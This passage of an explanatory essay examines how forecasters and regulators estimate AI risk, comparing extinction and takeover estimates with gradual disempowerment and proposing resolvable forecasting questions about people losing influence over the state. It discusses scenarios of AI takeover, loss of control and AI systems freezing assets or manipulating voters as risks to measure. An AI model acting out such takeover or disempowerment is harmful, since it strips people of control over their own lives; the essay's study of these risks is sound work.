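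Because the Institute changed the deadline and the outcomes together, this comparison can't show which mattered more. A survey after the 2022 tournament provides better evidence because it changed the deadline but kept the outcome the same. Assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%. When the deadline moved to 2200, the figures rose to 3% and 7%. The experts' figure was then a little over twice the superforecasters', down from six times.

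Broadening the outcome had a smaller effect. For 2100, the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and six times for catastrophe, although the gap in percentage points grew from 2.6 to 9.9. A longer deadline therefore probably did more to bring the two groups' estimates closer in 2023. But a catastrophe in the tournament still meant mass death, so these figures can't show how the Institute's addition of low well-being affected estimates.

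Both changes could also have raised the sceptics' figure. At a constant yearly risk, their estimate of 0.12% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.6% over a thousand years. To reach 30%, they must have expected a much higher yearly risk after 2100, thought the added outcomes were much more likely than existential catastrophe, or both.

The sceptics gave almost a one-in-three chance that AI eventually goes very badly, but a reader who sees only the 0.12% would conclude that they expect it to turn out fine. If diffuse risks take longer to unfold than takeover, a deadline of 2100 excludes a larger share of them.

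The participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median estimate was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. This is the closest the study comes to forecasting disempowerment, although the change need not be gradual or bad. The estimates show that forecasters will answer a question about influence without exact criteria.

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, close to the concerned group's 88%. Their date therefore implies that they expected humans to stay in charge for some 350 years after AI could do nearly all the cognitive work in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose their influence during such a period. The Institute lists this interval among the things it would like to explain, and it would be a good place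 to start a study of gradual disempowerment.

Even the broader question from 2023 misses part of that risk. People losing all control over their future wouldn't count if they reported being happy and their population held up. The Institute admits that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

### Turning a worry into a question

To produce better questions about AI risk, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each which events before 2100 would most change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. For each question, the writers considered cases in which the answer would be yes for the wrong reason, or no even though the feared event had happened.

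One expert feared that AI would lock many people out of control of their own lives in some area of administration, for example by putting them on a blacklist. The harm would be serious and the response inadequate. The writers called this an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". The answer is yes if AI systems do any of the following in some country by 2030:

- freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population, or assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year or more
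- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or more
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months or more
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year or more.

Superforecasters gave this question, which has "disempowerment" in its name, an average probability of 16% and experts gave it 37%, though only eight superforecasters and five experts answered. On the prediction site Manifold, where users bet play money, a nearly identical question stood at 34%, with very little trading.

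The question is easier to settle than the original worry, but it no longer matches that worry. It omits the expert's condition that the response is inadequate. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* mentions for comparison that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime. That is more than 1% of the population if each account belonged to a different person. If banks left such decisions to AI and the freezes lasted a year, routine fraud checks could make the answer yes. But the answer would be no in a country where everyone could vote, travel and use their bank account, even if the government ignored them.

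The only comment on Manifold's page complains that the criteria are far from what most people would call administrative disempowerment. The commenter thinks the phrase suggests an AI taking over a national government through blackmail, wealth or deadly force, whereas the criteria were meant to describe a gradual harm.

### What makes a question valuable

McCaslin and colleagues also measured how much each question would tell forecasters about extinction. The measure combines how likely an event is with how far it would change someone's estimate. If p is the probability of extinction, c the probability of the event, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of extinction with and without the event, the expected information is:

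c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. Dividing by the most any question could reveal gives the share of the uncertainty that a given question removes.

Administrative disempowerment ranked first among the questions for 2030, reducing the superforecasters' uncertainty by 3.55% on average. Almost all of this came from one superforecaster, whose uncertainty it reduced by 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%, half of the extinction risk this person saw came from scenarios in which the event happened. Three of the other seven superforecasters wouldn't have changed their estimate at all.

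A question about failing institutions did much worse. It asked whether any of three dramatic changes would happen by 2050: a fall in charitable donations in the United States, a rise in corruption there or in Europe, or a rise in autocracy around the world. Superforecasters gave this a 31% chance and experts 43%, but on average both groups said it would barely change their estimate of the chance of extinction.

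That result is reasonable, because corruption is unlikely to cause extinction. But it shows another way diffuse risks can be left out of the estimates. If researchers judge every question by how much it helps predict extinction, they will discard questions about slow decline, even when forecasters think the decline is quite likely. The same questions might score well if researchers judged them by how much they help predict a permanent loss of human influence.

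Answering detailed questions may also change the estimates. Months after the main survey, seven superforecasters worked through all 16 combinations of four dangerous events. By then, two had raised their overall estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the exercise or the AI news of the intervening months caused the increases.

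### Which questions people ask and answer

If forecasting sites rejected diffuse subjects, their questions about AI should contain few about society. McCaslin and colleagues sorted 265 existing questions, about 95% of them from Metaculus and Manifold, by topic. Some questions had more than one topic, so these are shares of all the labels:

| Topic | Existing questions | Questions from the interviews |
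|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 48% | 36% |
| Society, politics and economics | 33% | 24% |
| Keeping AI systems to their intended goals | 12% | 20% |
| Concrete harms from AI | 7% | 20% |

A third of the labels on existing questions concern society, politics or economics, which counts against a simple version of the claim that forecasting rules favour dangers with a clear causal story. Forecasting sites neglect concrete harms far more than they neglect these subjects. However, the social, political and economic category is broad. It includes questions about limits on computing power and Americans' views on AI risk, neither of which describes people losing influence.

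Users also have preferences about which questions they answer. The most popular Manifold question in the sample, about AI-made movies, had 1,023 traders, but the superforecasters judged it practically uninformative about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their own questions are less fun to answer. In August 2024 the Institute posted the most informative of these in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series, which stays open until July 2100, alongside the question of whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100.

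Forecasting sites also differ in which questions they accept. *Long list of AI questions* separates questions that suit a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, and calls the boundary "fairly arbitrary". More of its questions would suit Manifold, which accepts almost any question, than Metaculus, which requires explicit and rigorous criteria. So a diffuse risk that one site rejects might get a probability on another.

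Generating forecasting questions automatically could make this selection stronger or weaker. A program that depends on existing data will produce many questions about wages and few about whether voters still matter. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, say that earlier attempts relied on regularly updated data such as weather and share prices, which limited the variety of questions. They designed their system to produce more diverse ones.

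Experts already measure some diffuse harms. Political scientists, for example, rate how democratic countries are, which helps settle questions like the Institute's about democracies sliding into authoritarianism. The published probabilities for gradual disempowerment itself come mostly from individuals such as Critch and Duvenaud.

### Diagrams without probabilities

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws a flowchart for each of six dangers, including a biological attack, a cyberattack, a sudden loss of control and a gradual loss of control.

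The flowchart for gradual loss of control starts with capable, widely used AI systems. People lose their paid work to these systems, can no longer afford basic necessities, and then lose their autonomy. The chart leaves out another version of gradual disempowerment, in which people live well on a state income but have no power.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* explicitly assigns no probabilities to any of its six dangers, so it doesn't favour takeover by giving it a number. It notes that writers on sudden loss of control rarely describe concrete scenarios, because they argue that catastrophe is the default result of building superintelligence. That observation counts against the view that takeover gets numbers because its causal story is clear.

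A cyberattack would be much easier to quantify. Suppose criminals make 200 serious attempts a year on a country's hospitals, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the damage triples to $600 million. Investigators can count attempts and successes, insurers can add up the costs, and forecasters can check the estimate against the next year's figures.

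An estimator could also put numbers on the flowchart for gradual loss of control. Employment statistics would help with the early steps, and surveys of household spending would help with the step about necessities. No records exist for the last step, in which people permanently lose their autonomy, but takeover estimates also lack records for their last step, in which AI systems defeat humanity. The comparison with cyberattacks therefore explains why experts find some AI harms easier to quantify than others, but not why takeover has more numerical estimates than slow disempowerment.

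### What European companies have to look for

Regulators make a similar selection when they tell companies what to assess. The European Union has a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* says that the code lists four systemic risks:

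- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation.

None of these "systemic" risks is mainly diffuse. Harmful manipulation comes closest, since a model could distort public debate through millions of small conversations. Loss of control could in principle be gradual. But the code describes risk modelling as tracing how a risk "stemming from a model" might arise, which suits a danger that one model can cause. If 20 companies' models each replace 3% of a country's workers, each company could truthfully report a small effect while 60% of the workers lose their jobs.

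The code also lists features that help identify a systemic risk. Gradual disempowerment has two of them, because its effects compound and are hard to reverse, but it lacks another, high velocity.

This selection has a practical reason. A company can test before release whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but no laboratory test can show how the model will affect tax revenue in 2040. Most of the useful measures against gradual loss of control would come after release, as governments manage how society uses AI and make sure people can still meet their needs, so a company's safety report is a poor place to assess them.

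### Four questions about losing influence over the state

The questions below illustrate how much a forecaster can recover when the claim is that people in one large democracy will lose their influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states listen to people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The first three questions test whether that need has shrunk, and the last tests whether voters still get what they want. The dates and thresholds are invented.

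| Question for 31 December 2040 | Judge | Why the answer could be yes although people keep their influence | Why it could be no although they lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do taxes on wages provide less than half the share of state revenue that they did in 2025? | Finance ministry accounts | Voters chose to tax land instead | A few very highly paid workers still provide the revenue |
| Do AI systems decide more than half of welfare claims without human review? | National audit office | Parliament writes the rules, and anyone can appeal to a human | Officials approve whatever the AI recommends |
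| Do the police and army employ fewer than half as many people as in 2025? | Official staffing figures | A peace treaty allowed the country to shrink its army | Staff numbers are steady, but automated weapons could replace them at any time |
| Has the government adopted fewer than a tenth of the policy changes that at least 70% of voters supported in 2035? | A panel of political scientists | A recession made most of them unaffordable | AI-written news persuaded voters to want what the government had already planned |

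Every question has a date and a judge, so a site could publish all four. Suppose the forecasts are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Depending on how much the events overlap, the chance that at least one answer is yes could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and the chance that all four are yes could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. To get a forecast for either combination, the site would have to post a separate question about it.

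A forecaster would still have to judge what the answers mean. Suppose two people agree that there is a 10% chance that all four answers will be yes. If that happens, one thinks people would almost certainly recover their influence later and gives a 5% chance of permanent loss, while the other gives 80%. The risk from this route is then 0.5% for one and 8% for the other, a sixteenfold difference, although they agree about everything that anyone can check in 2040. Similarly, in 2023 the concerned and sceptical groups gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100, but very different probabilities that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then.

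Another question could narrow that gap a little: if a party that promises to replace AI systems with human officials wins a national election by 2045, will the number of human officials rise by at least a fifth within three years? A yes would be good evidence that voters could still reverse the shift to AI. But if no such party wins, the question will never resolve, and nobody could tell whether voters were content with the AI systems or had already lost the power to object.
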